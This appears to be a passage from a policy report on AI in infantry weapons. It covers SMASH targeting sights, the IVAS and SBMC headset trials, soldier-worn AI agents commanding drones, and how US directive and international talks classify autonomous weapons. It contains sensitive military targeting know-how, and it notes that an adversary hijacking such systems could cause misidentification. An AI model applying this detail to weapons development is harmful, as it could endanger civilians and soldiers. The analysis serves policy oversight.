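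Combat in Lebanon is a harsher but imperfect test. Israel ordered 2,250 SMASH sights in 2018 for its infantry brigades and elite units, according to Who Profits, a group that campaigns against companies' involvement in the Israeli occupation. Yet *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reports that small attack drones caused most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the ceasefire of April 2026 and mid-June. *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* (Fabian, 2026) describes an attack that April in which a drone killed one soldier and wounded six. Two more drones then flew at the troops and the helicopter collecting the wounded. Footage shows soldiers firing at a drone just before it crashed a few metres away.

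Fabian doesn't identify the soldiers' sights, so the attack can't count as a failure of SMASH. It does show that owning thousands of the sights had not solved the problem, and Israeli officials acknowledged that they lacked an effective counter to fibre-optic drones. The army has since sought shotguns for drones within 50 metres, according to Israel Hayom (2026), which describes the sight as suited to medium and long ranges. In contrast, Army Recognition's *U.S. Orders More SMASH 2000LE Fire Control Systems* (2026) describes the sight as most useful in the "last 100 meters". A buyer would need hit rates at each distance to resolve the disagreement.

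### Who is buying it

American orders have grown quickly all the same.

| Date | Buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US Army | $13 million |
| March 2026 | Pentagon counter-drone task force | $2.4 million |
| May 2026 | US Army | $10.7 million |
| June 2026 | US Navy | $1.8 million |
| June 2026 | US Marine Corps | $3.4 million, or $5.8 million with options |
| September 2026 | Pentagon counter-drone task force | Up to $150 million over three years |

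The last figure, from The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems*, is a maximum, and the number of sights will depend on later orders. According to the same article, thousands are already in use across the US forces.

Some reports make the sights look more expensive than they are. Schogol describes the March order as $6.1 million for just over 200 scopes, but that sum also bought a separate counter-drone system, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Smart Shooter, AeroVironment win JIATF-401 C-UAS contracts*. If the $2.4 million contract covers the 210 sights in that order, each cost about $11,400. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, called the purchase a step in the right direction but said it "does not solve that problem".

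The Marine Corps planned to start issuing the sight in October 2025, with priority for units about to deploy. Schogol reported in *Marines on way to Middle East seen using rifles* (2026) that Marines heading there were training with it aboard ship by April 2026. The British Army announced an initial order of 225 in *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*. Germany also uses Smart Shooter's systems. The sight weighs about 1.1 kilograms, more than 4 percent of the 25 kilograms that the US Army wants a soldier to carry.

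### People as targets and remote mounts

SMASH can also lock on to people. Thompson told Task & Purpose that a double click switches the sight from ground targets to drones, which have "a much smaller center of mass". Little has been published about how often soldiers have used the ground setting to shoot at people, or how often the sight has tracked the wrong person.

The use of the company's remote mounts around civilians is better documented. In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled Smart Shooter turret over a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* quotes a local activist, Issa Amro, who objected that hundreds of people passed by and that "any failure of this technology could impact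 many people". Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* reports the army's reply that it was examining remote control for approved crowd-dispersal methods and that this did not include live fire.

The reply suggests that a mistake would do limited harm, but it doesn't address Amro's point about failure, since a stun grenade fired in error can still injure someone. Residents of al-Arub, a refugee camp in the West Bank, told Who Profits that turrets had repeatedly fired tear gas at the camp's hillside. It is unclear whether the software locked on to individual people at either place.

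The company also sells the SMASH Hopper, a remote-controlled mount for an assault rifle. It weighs 15 kilograms, has day and night cameras and detects targets automatically, according to Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station*. Israel's defence ministry has ordered Hoppers for 5.8 million shekels, or about $1.9 million, according to Smart Shooter's *In the Press*. An operator behind cover is in less danger and may be able to take longer to decide. But he sees the scene only through cameras, and may not hear someone call out that they surrender.

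Ynetnews says a more advanced version, for heavier weapons on vehicles or robots, "fires autonomously after human authorization". This could mean that a person approves fire at one particular drone, or at any drone that enters an area. In the second case, the software would also choose the target, whereas the soldier chooses it with the rifle sight. Smart Shooter has also built the SMASH Dragon, a mount that lets a small multicopter carry a rifle or grenade launcher. Lappin and Binnie report in *Smart Shooter unveils multicopter gun system* that the company said it had completed live-fire tests. The operator sees the sight's view over a radio link, so a weak link could leave them deciding whether to fire from an outdated image while the tracker follows the target in a current one.

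## Soldier headsets in army trials

A soldier with night-vision goggles, a thermal rifle sight and a map on a phone has to look at them one at a time. A headset can combine all three in one view and add marks from recognition software. The US Army's most expensive attempt to build one was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens 2, which draws images over the wearer's view. In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025).

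DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon testing office's annual report for 2022, lists what each soldier wore: a see-through display with low-light and thermal cameras, a computer called a puck, a radio and three batteries. The display showed the Tactical Assault Kit map and, over a wireless link, the picture from the rifle's thermal sight, so a soldier could aim without putting his eye to the scope. In 2019 DOT&E named artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies the Army meant to use in IVAS, but its later descriptions of the system don't mention them.

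### Early tests, 2019 to 2021

The first soldiers and marines to try IVAS rated it favourably in surveys. In March 2019, at Fort Pickett in Virginia, they used HoloLens headsets with an added thermal camera to find their way, clear six rooms of virtual enemies and look for hidden people in the dark. DOT&E recommended a harder test, in which platoons with IVAS and a platoon without it would each face a strong opposing force.

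In a second test that autumn, a platoon of 49 carried out ambushes and attacks in daylight and twilight. According to DOT&E, the IVAS headset was most useful while the platoon was moving, when it helped soldiers keep formation and spot opponents who would otherwise have stayed hidden. It was least useful indoors, at night and in close contact with the enemy. As the moonlight faded, wearers detected fewer people with the low-light cameras. The thermal image lagged, which made it hard to walk. The shock of firing a rifle sometimes blanked or froze the screen.

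Army Rangers and Special Forces soldiers saw little improvement over their existing equipment. They did like the functions that identified persons of interest and translated text, both of which depend on recognition software. DOT&E gives no error rates for either, so the soldiers' approval shows only that they wanted such functions.

In December 2020 the Pentagon authorised the Army to buy up to 10,000 headsets. In April 2021, soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina used IVAS on a 48-hour company mission, and testers compared it with current equipment in several events. The public edition of DOT&E's report for 2021 withholds the results but recommends that the Army work out how soldiers would charge their batteries on a 72-hour mission. Roque's *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds* describes the restricted edition, which reports that soldiers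 had headaches, nausea and neck strain and could not complete essential combat tasks. Stars and Stripes (2022) quotes the testing office as writing that IVAS "has not yet demonstrated the capability to serve as a fighting goggle".

The Army had surveyed soldiers after each IVAS test but had never set a minimum satisfaction level, so no survey result could count as a failure. The Defense Department's inspector general warned in *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) that this could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers might not want to use. The Army rejected a recommendation to write a general policy on setting such levels, arguing that its regulations already covered it.

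### The 2022 trial

The fullest public comparison took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its current equipment, which included night-vision goggles and the Nett Warrior phone map. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, one for individuals shooting from fixed positions, one for two-person "buddy teams" advancing, and one for a whole squad moving and firing. They used each range by day and by night, with IVAS and with their current equipment.

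DOT&E reports that the company accomplished its missions more successfully with its current equipment than with IVAS. On the buddy-team range, soldiers with IVAS hit fewer targets and were slower to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headache, nausea, neck strain or tunnel vision. Soldiers preferred their current equipment, and complained that IVAS was bulky, broke down, showed poor images in low light, limited their side vision, and made it difficult to shoot and impossible to tell friend from foe.

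Keller (2022), in *The Army's futuristic new goggles are a literal pain in the neck*, adds details from an unpublished test report that Bloomberg obtained. Most of the soldiers who had symptoms said the symptoms began within three hours. In a separate Army report, one tester said the light from the display "would have gotten us killed" in combat.

The mission result is weak evidence, because if the equipment made no difference, the one mission without IVAS would have gone best of the three about one time in three by chance. The soldiers also knew their own goggles much better than IVAS. The firing ranges gave a fairer comparison, because soldiers used both sets of equipment on each, but in its public account DOT&E gives no hit rates and reports a difference only for the buddy teams. DOT&E also doesn't say how many soldiers had symptoms with their current goggles, which put weight on the helmet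 too.

Even so, a headset that costs more and adds weight has to be clearly better than what it replaces, and there was no sign in the trial that IVAS was. IVAS 1.0 also ran for less time between serious failures than earlier versions had in April 2021 and March 2022. DOT&E writes that this measure "is improving", which is hard to reconcile with those results. A year later, DOT&E wrote that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective in combat, because the Army did not intend to mass-produce that version. The trial is therefore good evidence against IVAS 1.0 but weaker evidence against later designs.

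### How much the trial reveals about AI

The trial compared two complete sets of equipment, so it can't show what any one part contributed. Most of the complaints concern the display, cameras, weight and reliability, and would apply equally to a headset without recognition software. DOT&E's public account includes no event in which software marked possible targets, and no count of wrong marks.

The complaint about telling friend from foe is harder to interpret. The picture may have lacked detail, since identifying a person takes far more detail than detecting one. The symbols for friendly soldiers may also have appeared late or in the wrong place. A test in March 2022 hints that the cameras were the problem, because soldiers were no more satisfied with their ability to detect and recognise enemies after Microsoft had improved the display. The evidence is weak, though, because the improvement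 varied from one headset to the next.

Spending on software was small too. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists software costs for the last two stages of IVAS as $8.3 million, or 0.64 percent of the total, and $95.3 million, or 17.47 percent. Those shares imply total costs of about $1.3 billion and $545 million, so software accounted for less than 6 percent of the combined total. Microsoft had already written much of the basic HoloLens software, so this share understates the work that went into the software.

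An army could separate the effects by giving the same soldiers one new function at a time.

| First condition | Second condition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Current goggles | New headset with no marks | Display, cameras and weight |
| New headset with no marks | Same headset with friendly positions | Shared map |
| Same headset with friendly positions | Same headset with recognition marks as well | Recognition software |

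Ho, Tombu and colleagues tested something close to the second row in their simulation, where showing friendly positions helped section leaders engage the enemy faster. A shared map may therefore be worth having even if IVAS displayed it poorly, though a simulation can't show whether the benefit would last despite neck strain and a frozen screen. The last row matters most for AI, and testers would have to count false marks there because people in laboratory experiments can do worse with false marks than with none.

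### The end of IVAS

The Army kept buying IVAS headsets after the trial. According to the Congressional Research Service, it bought 5,000 version 1.0 headsets in 2022 and 5,000 version 1.1 headsets, which had a better low-light camera, in 2023. The Army planned to equip most of its infantry with version 1.2, which had a redesigned display and a field of view of 60 degrees instead of 70.

Version 1.2 never had an operational test, which is a test under realistic combat conditions. DOT&E's report for 2024 describes smaller events, including one in August 2024 in which two squads checked whether the new shape worked with their weapons and how well the cameras performed. The Army had scheduled an operational assessment for April 2025, but that month it approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril, cancelled the assessment and stopped work on IVAS, according to DOT&E's report for 2025.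 Anduril had already added AI based on its Lattice software to the IVAS equipment, so the cancellation removed a chance to test that software with soldiers in the field.

GAO reports that the nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions are obsolete and will stay in storage. That stage cost $1.3 billion, or about $130,000 per headset. GAO also found that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the weight on the helmet or the poor performance in low light. An Army spokesperson disagreed in Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, saying that version 1.2's low-light performance and reliability had improved enough but that it cost too much to produce in large numbers. An operational test could have settled the disagreement. The Army now uses the roughly 400 prototypes of version 1.2 as stand-ins for the next system, and soldiers have worn them on the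 US border with Mexico.

GAO's most useful criticism for other buyers is that the IVAS programme collected soldiers' opinions at every stage but did not build enough of them into the next design. According to C4ISRNET (2026), Anduril now promotes its own headset as drawing on 260,000 hours of soldier input from IVAS.

### Soldier Borne Mission Command

Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC) is the Army's replacement for IVAS. It is meant to give soldiers in units up to company size a day-and-night display connected to the map software they already use. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* reports that the Army wants a "fight first" system, with training as an extra benefit, and asked companies how they would prevent nausea. Three companies are building prototypes.

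| Company | Award | Design | Progress reported by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | $159 million, 2025 | Glasses with a separate night sensor, to be replaced by a digital night display | Rangers tested early sets in August 2026 |
| Rivet | $195 million, 2025 | Militarised smart glasses called Hard Spec | Delivered 70 prototypes |
| Twenty-Six Defense, formerly Elbit America | Up to $120.5 million, 2026 | Fighter-pilot displays combined with night vision | Planned to deliver and test prototypes in 2026 |

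The last award is a ceiling, and the Army had committed only $10 million of it by late February, according to contract data from HigherGov (2026). Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort, Will Test Prototypes* reported that the company plans tests this year. In October, Elbit America showed Primex, a lightweight headset that combines low-light and thermal images. According to Terrill, the company argues that Primex is lower-risk because it builds on technology soldiers already use, including night-vision goggles the company currently makes. That argument is reasonable after IVAS, but testing would have to confirm it.

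The Ranger tests took place at Anduril's site in Seattle. Quay Barnett, who runs the company's work on soldier equipment, described the conditions as "field-like". Anduril later told DefenseScoop that it still owned the headsets used in the tests and that they were not formal deliveries under the contract. It was waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments. Barnett said the company had cut some operations from 21 button clicks to two, which should help a soldier under fire, but the only public account of how the tests went is the company's.

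Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes of its redesigned headset, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027. Barnett said the Army could choose a supplier and award a production contract in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. That leaves time for a trial as long as the one in 2022, if the Army schedules it before choosing a supplier.

Another, possibly simpler option is to connect Lattice to the Army's existing Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular, a plan Munoz reports in *L3Harris, Anduril to unveil SBMC prototype at Project Convergence*. Soldiers in the 2022 trial preferred goggles of this type to IVAS, so the combination might add shared information while keeping a picture they like. It would also make a good baseline for testing the new headsets.

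### Seeing through a screen at night

Anduril's first design puts a bar of night-vision sensors over a pair of glasses after dark, but Barnett said the company does not believe this design is right for night use. In the redesign, the soldier will look at a digital picture on small screens close to the eyes, which lets the software place the same marks on the view by night as by day. Anduril expects the field of view to be about 70 percent wider than that of current night-vision goggles.

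A wider view would address the complaint about side vision, but it can shorten the distance at which a soldier recognises people. Current goggles typically show about 40 degrees, so 70 percent more would be about 68. By Johnson's averages, a soldier using a thermal camera with 640 pixels across its view could recognise a person at about 86 metres if the view were 40 degrees wide, and at about 51 metres if it were 68. Anduril's screens will have 4K resolution, but they can't show detail that the camera did not record. The company also plans new cameras, which may make up for the lost distance.

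Delay is the other difficulty. When a soldier turns her head, the picture or the marks on it are wrong by

angle = turning speed × delay.

If a soldier turns her head at 100 degrees per second and the system takes 50 milliseconds to respond, the error is 5 degrees. With see-through glasses, only the marks lag, so a yellow box placed on a garden wall drifts off it until she stops turning. With a digital display, the whole scene lags. The box can stay on the wall, but she sees the turn later than her inner ear senses it.

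Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says this mismatch is why people get sick in headsets. His explanation is sound, and he has long experience with virtual reality as the founder of the headset maker Oculus. He told DefenseScoop in 2025 that "nobody is getting sick" in Anduril's EagleEye hardware, but he did not say how many people had worn it or for how long. Soldiers on a night march may also respond differently from people at a demonstration. Most of the affected soldiers in the 2022 trial noticed symptoms within three hours, so a half-hour session could easily miss the problem.

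A headset can also hurt the wearer's neck if too much of its weight is in front of the head. Anduril says EagleEye moves the battery into the soldier's chest armour. This reduces the load on the neck but not the total weight the soldier carries.

### Language models and AI agents

Anduril and Rivet both want soldiers to talk to their equipment. Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril was spending its own money on voice control and saw great potential in "frontier models being body worn", which goes beyond what the Army has asked for. An AI agent is a large language model, software that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, connected to other tools so it can carry out a task in several steps. In Terrill (2026), *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, describes a soldier who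 commands an AI agent, which in turn commands robots and drones.

Such a system might work like this for the squad leader by the garden. She says "look behind that wall". Software turns her speech into text, and the agent uses her position and the direction she faces to work out which wall she means. It sends a free drone there. Recognition software on the drone labels a warm shape as a person, and the agent tells her through an earpiece that there is one person behind the wall. She keeps both hands on her rifle, and no one in the squad has to stop to fly the drone.

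The weakness is that every step has to work. If there are five steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent

of the time. Some failures would be obvious, such as a drone that doesn't take off. But if the agent picks the wrong wall, the answer sounds just as convincing. The headset could reduce this risk by highlighting the wall and waiting for her to confirm it, at the cost of a second or two. A spoken summary can also hide doubt. If the recognition software gave the shape a score of 0.62 for "person", "one person behind the wall" sounds more certain than it should.

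A model's size limits where it can run. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which a phone-sized computer can hold, while one with 500 billion needs about 250 gigabytes. The most capable models would therefore probably run on a vehicle or at headquarters, and soldiers would lose access to them when the enemy jammed the radio. A smaller model on a computer carried by the soldier would keep working, but it would use more of the battery that already powers the display, cameras and radio.

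No trial of a language model worn by soldiers appears to be public. The closest evidence from IVAS is that Rangers and Special Forces soldiers liked its text translation in 2019. Translation is one of the safer uses because a soldier can often check a doubtful phrase by asking again. Marra's idea of an agent that commands drones needs much stronger evidence. A useful trial would give squads the same drones with and without the agent, and count how often the agent sent a drone to the wrong place and how often the soldier noticed.

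Security matters more once a soldier can give orders through a headset. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who took control of IVAS could make it misidentify people, which might lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and could also take over drones. The 2022 trial found weaknesses to hacking and electronic attack, but the details are classified. An agent in charge of several drones would let a single intruder do more damage. Anduril's controller already has a setting that instantly clears the display to give the soldier an unobstructed view. A soldier with an agent would also need a quick way to take back control of the drones.

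## Which infantry systems count as autonomous weapons

Under US policy, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who chooses the target. The Department of Defense set this policy in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. When a soldier tells an AI agent to send a drone behind a wall, software carries out most of the task, but that alone doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon.

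### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". The system still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class, such as every tank of one model, is too broad to count as a specific target group.

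In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the weapon onto the target. An army can therefore automate nearly every step from detecting a target to hitting it without creating an autonomous weapon, as long as the operator controls which targets to attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Even a gun with crude software would be autonomous if it fired at any warm object without an operator selecting the target.

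Weapons in both categories must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A US government paper from 2018 called it a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. The directive therefore doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle in a certain valley for 20 minutes may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the vehicle it hits.

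The testing duties also apply to both categories. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and retest it after software changes. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its operating environment that call for more testing. Displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do. These duties address many of the problems that distribution shift and software updates cause for recognition software.

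The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves the Department to decide what is acceptable. A sight that tracked the wrong target once in 100 locks and one that did so once in 10,000 could both comply.

Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it in operations. Among other things, they check the legal review, the test results and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. The table shows where this review applies.

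| Equipment | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone, or equipment that isn't part of a weapon system | No | No |
| Munition that an operator steers by hand | No | No |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends an occupied installation or a vehicle against attacking equipment | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Yes | No |
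| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes |

The Congressional Research Service writes that the review also covers some semi-autonomous systems, but the directive requires it only for those that also have an autonomous mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department to notify Congress of any waiver.

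### A headset that highlights people

A headset that draws a box around a person is not an autonomous weapon, because it can't fire. It is less clear whether the directive applies to it at all. The functions listed for semi-autonomous weapons include "cuing potential targets to operators", which the headset does. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and it uses the definition in the Department's dictionary, which has traditionally been a weapon plus the equipment and people it needs to be self-sufficient. A rifle works without a headset, so the headset may not count as part of the weapon. The case for counting it is stronger if it shows the picture from the rifle's thermal sight so that the soldier can aim with it.

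Neither reading leads to a senior review, so the difference mainly affects testing. If the headset is part of a weapon system, the directive requires the Army to test its recognition software realistically, repeat the tests after changes and teach soldiers its limits. If it isn't, the directive doesn't require these steps, though the Army may still take them under its ordinary rules for buying equipment. The box the squad leader sees over the garden wall comes from an unarmed drone and a display, so the software behind it could fall outside the directive, even though she might shoot because of it.

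### A sight that times the shot

A sight like SMASH, which holds the shot until the rifle lines up with the target's predicted position, is clearly semi-autonomous. The soldier has already chosen the target by locking on to it, and the directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may have. The directive excludes unguided munitions, which include rifle bullets, but this exclusion does not cover the sight, which does the timing and is not a munition.

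The tracker may jump from one drone to another, or from one man to the man beside him. The software has then changed the target, but the sight is still semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage. If the rifle fires, the Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, the use of force against someone or something the operator did not mean to attack. A buyer therefore can't tell from the semi-autonomous category how often such mistakes happen.

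Smart Shooter's advanced remote mount is harder to classify because it is unclear what its operator authorises. The mount would be semi-autonomous if the operator approves fire at one particular drone, but autonomous if the operator approves fire at any drone that enters an area, because "any drone" is a general class of target.

The mount might still not need the senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend installations or vehicles against fast or massed attacks by equipment such as drones. A mount on a troop carrier could qualify, and so could one that protects a robot. But the exemption doesn't mention soldiers on foot, so the same mount set down beside a patrol in open country might not qualify, although the patrol has less protection than the troop carrier's crew. A position that the patrol holds overnight could perhaps count as an installation, but a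 ditch where it stops for ten minutes probably wouldn't. The exemption never covers a weapon that selects people as targets.

### A drone that searches and proposes targets

The Army's squad drone is autonomous in the everyday sense because it searches an area on its own, but the directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous. If the drone is armed or part of a system with a weapon, the targets it proposes are cues, and the system is semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to attack.

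People can reasonably disagree about when the operator has selected a target. The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target or group of targets "for engagement". On a narrow reading, the operator selects the target by approving it. On a broader reading, software that reduces 200 people in a village to three proposals has done most of the selecting, especially if the operator has only a few seconds and sees nothing else. The narrow reading fits the text better, because the directive expressly allows cueing. However, the directive allows software to prioritise "selected targets", which suggests ranking targets after the operator has chosen them. A drone that ranks every person it finds and shows only the top three goes further, because it ranks people before the operator has chosen any.

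The directive also sets no minimum time or amount of information for an approval. In the earlier example where one person in a hundred was armed, about two thirds of the detector's flags were wrong. An operator who approved every flag would mostly be selecting unarmed people, yet the system would still count as semi-autonomous. The requirement for appropriate judgment is the main protection against such a system, and its strength depends on how the Department interprets it.

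Spoken orders are also hard to classify, because the same words can leave different decisions to the software. Suppose a squad leader tells an AI agent to have an armed drone attack "whoever is behind that wall". If she has just seen three people there on the drone's thermal image, she has probably selected a specific group. If she has seen no image, she has selected only a place, and the software will decide whom to attack there, which makes the system much closer to an autonomous weapon.

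### A drone that loses its link

Jamming often cuts the link to a drone in the last part of its flight. If the operator has already chosen a particular vehicle and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, the drone is semi-autonomous, because the directive allows "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets". It remains semi-autonomous even though the operator can no longer call it off. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and in that time someone may come out of a house and stand beside the vehicle.

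A drone is an autonomous weapon if it is designed so that, when its link fails before the operator has chosen a target, it attacks the first tank it recognises. This is true even if the mode is only a backup that soldiers rarely expect to use. A software update that adds such a mode can therefore mean that a drone needs senior review when it previously did not.

The disputed case is a drone that loses sight of its target and then finds what appears to be the same target. A tank that drives at 10 metres per second and is out of sight for 15 seconds could be anywhere within 150 metres, an area of about seven hectares. If two similar tanks are in that area when the drone regains its view, the software has to choose between them. If the operator had selected the whole formation, both tanks are targets he chose. If he had selected one tank, the software may now be selecting a target itself, and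 the directive gives no rule for when homing in on a target becomes searching for one.

It does require a weapon to stop an attack or get new instructions from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the time, area and other limits its operators intended. A drone without a link can't get new instructions, so it has to stop. A maker could build this rule in by setting a short time limit for finding a lost target again and a minimum similarity between the old and new images of the target. Stricter limits would cause more attacks to fail, so units under heavy jamming would have a reason to loosen them.

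Many drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. If a pilot steers such an armed drone by hand all the way to the target, it could fall under the exclusion for manually guided munitions, which includes wire-guided munitions as an example. If the drone instead locks onto the target automatically for the last few seconds, it would be semi-autonomous, and the testing duties would apply.

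### The overdue revision and the argument over definitions

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December no revised directive appears to be public. By law, the Department must report and explain any change to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

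The Department is reorganising its drone forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command to start operating by October 2027. The memo's deadlines cover careers in robotics, new legal powers and the choice of a commander, but none concerns how the Department classifies or reviews weapons.

Analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. Bondar and Mande, of the think tank CSIS, would extend the definition to targeting software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for narrower fixes. There is a good case for covering the software, because a recognition error can lead to a wrong shot whether the software is in a missile or a headset, and the current text may leave the headset out. But if every device that proposes a target counted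 as an autonomous weapon, a rifle sight that draws boxes around possible targets could need approval from some of the Department's most senior officials, and might need it again after a major update. That would give the Army a reason to delay improving the software.

The directive already separates testing from senior review, so the Department could solve much of the problem without changing the definition of an autonomous weapon. It could apply the testing requirements to any software whose output soldiers use to choose targets, including the software in the headset and the unarmed search drone, and keep senior review for weapons that choose targets themselves. The Department would still need a separate rule for how much an operator must see before his approval counts as a selection.

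Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Department would prevent friendly fire. The directive treats an attack on a friendly soldier as an unintended engagement, and senior reviewers have to consider risks to anyone who isn't a target. But it doesn't require a weapon to have data on where friendly soldiers are. A live map would help only partly, because the symbols on it lag behind soldiers' real positions.

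The Department has also been in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over their use in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to allow this use, while the Department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The directive could not resolve the dispute, because it permits such weapons after review and doesn't govern the terms on which a company sells its software.

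### The Senate's proposed rules

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added provisions to its draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Department could then no longer drop the process by revising the directive. The committee also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

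The provisions make the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems covered, intervene, stop them, and switch to manual control if something failed. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. A central incident database would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could be particularly useful for infantry equipment, where few error rates are public. If a soldier shot the wrong person, investigators could check what the software had marked and with what score. At about 200 bytes for a report and 10 kilobytes for a small image, a record of 1,000 marks would need about 10 megabytes, so storage would not be a serious obstacle. It would be harder to get the data off a device when radio links are weak, or to recover it when the device is lost. It is also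 uncertain whether the rules would cover a headset that only shows marks.

The committee would have the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, check that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. DOT&E produced much of the public evidence against IVAS, and it could hardly run more such tests with a third of the money. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding what to include in the defence bill, so the provisions may change or disappear.

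### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This wording was provisional, since the group treats nothing as agreed until everything is agreed.

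Equipment that only advises a soldier appears to fall outside this description, because a person acts between the advice and the attack. A headset or an unarmed search drone could still be part of a system that falls within it. For example, if a search drone finds a man, the network passes his position to a remote-controlled gun, and the gun fires without anyone approving the shot, the devices have together identified, selected and engaged a target. An army could not avoid such a rule by dividing the work among several devices.

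*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), similarly describes autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or exactly when and where. This description fits a drone searching for any tank much better than a drone homing in on a tank its operator has chosen. In a working paper for the talks in August, the ICRC (2026) considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though it wanted several important additions.

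The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate for a binding treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block to Russia. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

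Russia argues that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, while most of the participating governments replied that this law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States prefers voluntary rules. It argued in 2018 that automatic identification and targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of software that has proved reliable where the army is fighting, but the tests of recognition software in unfamiliar places show that this advantage could disappear quickly.

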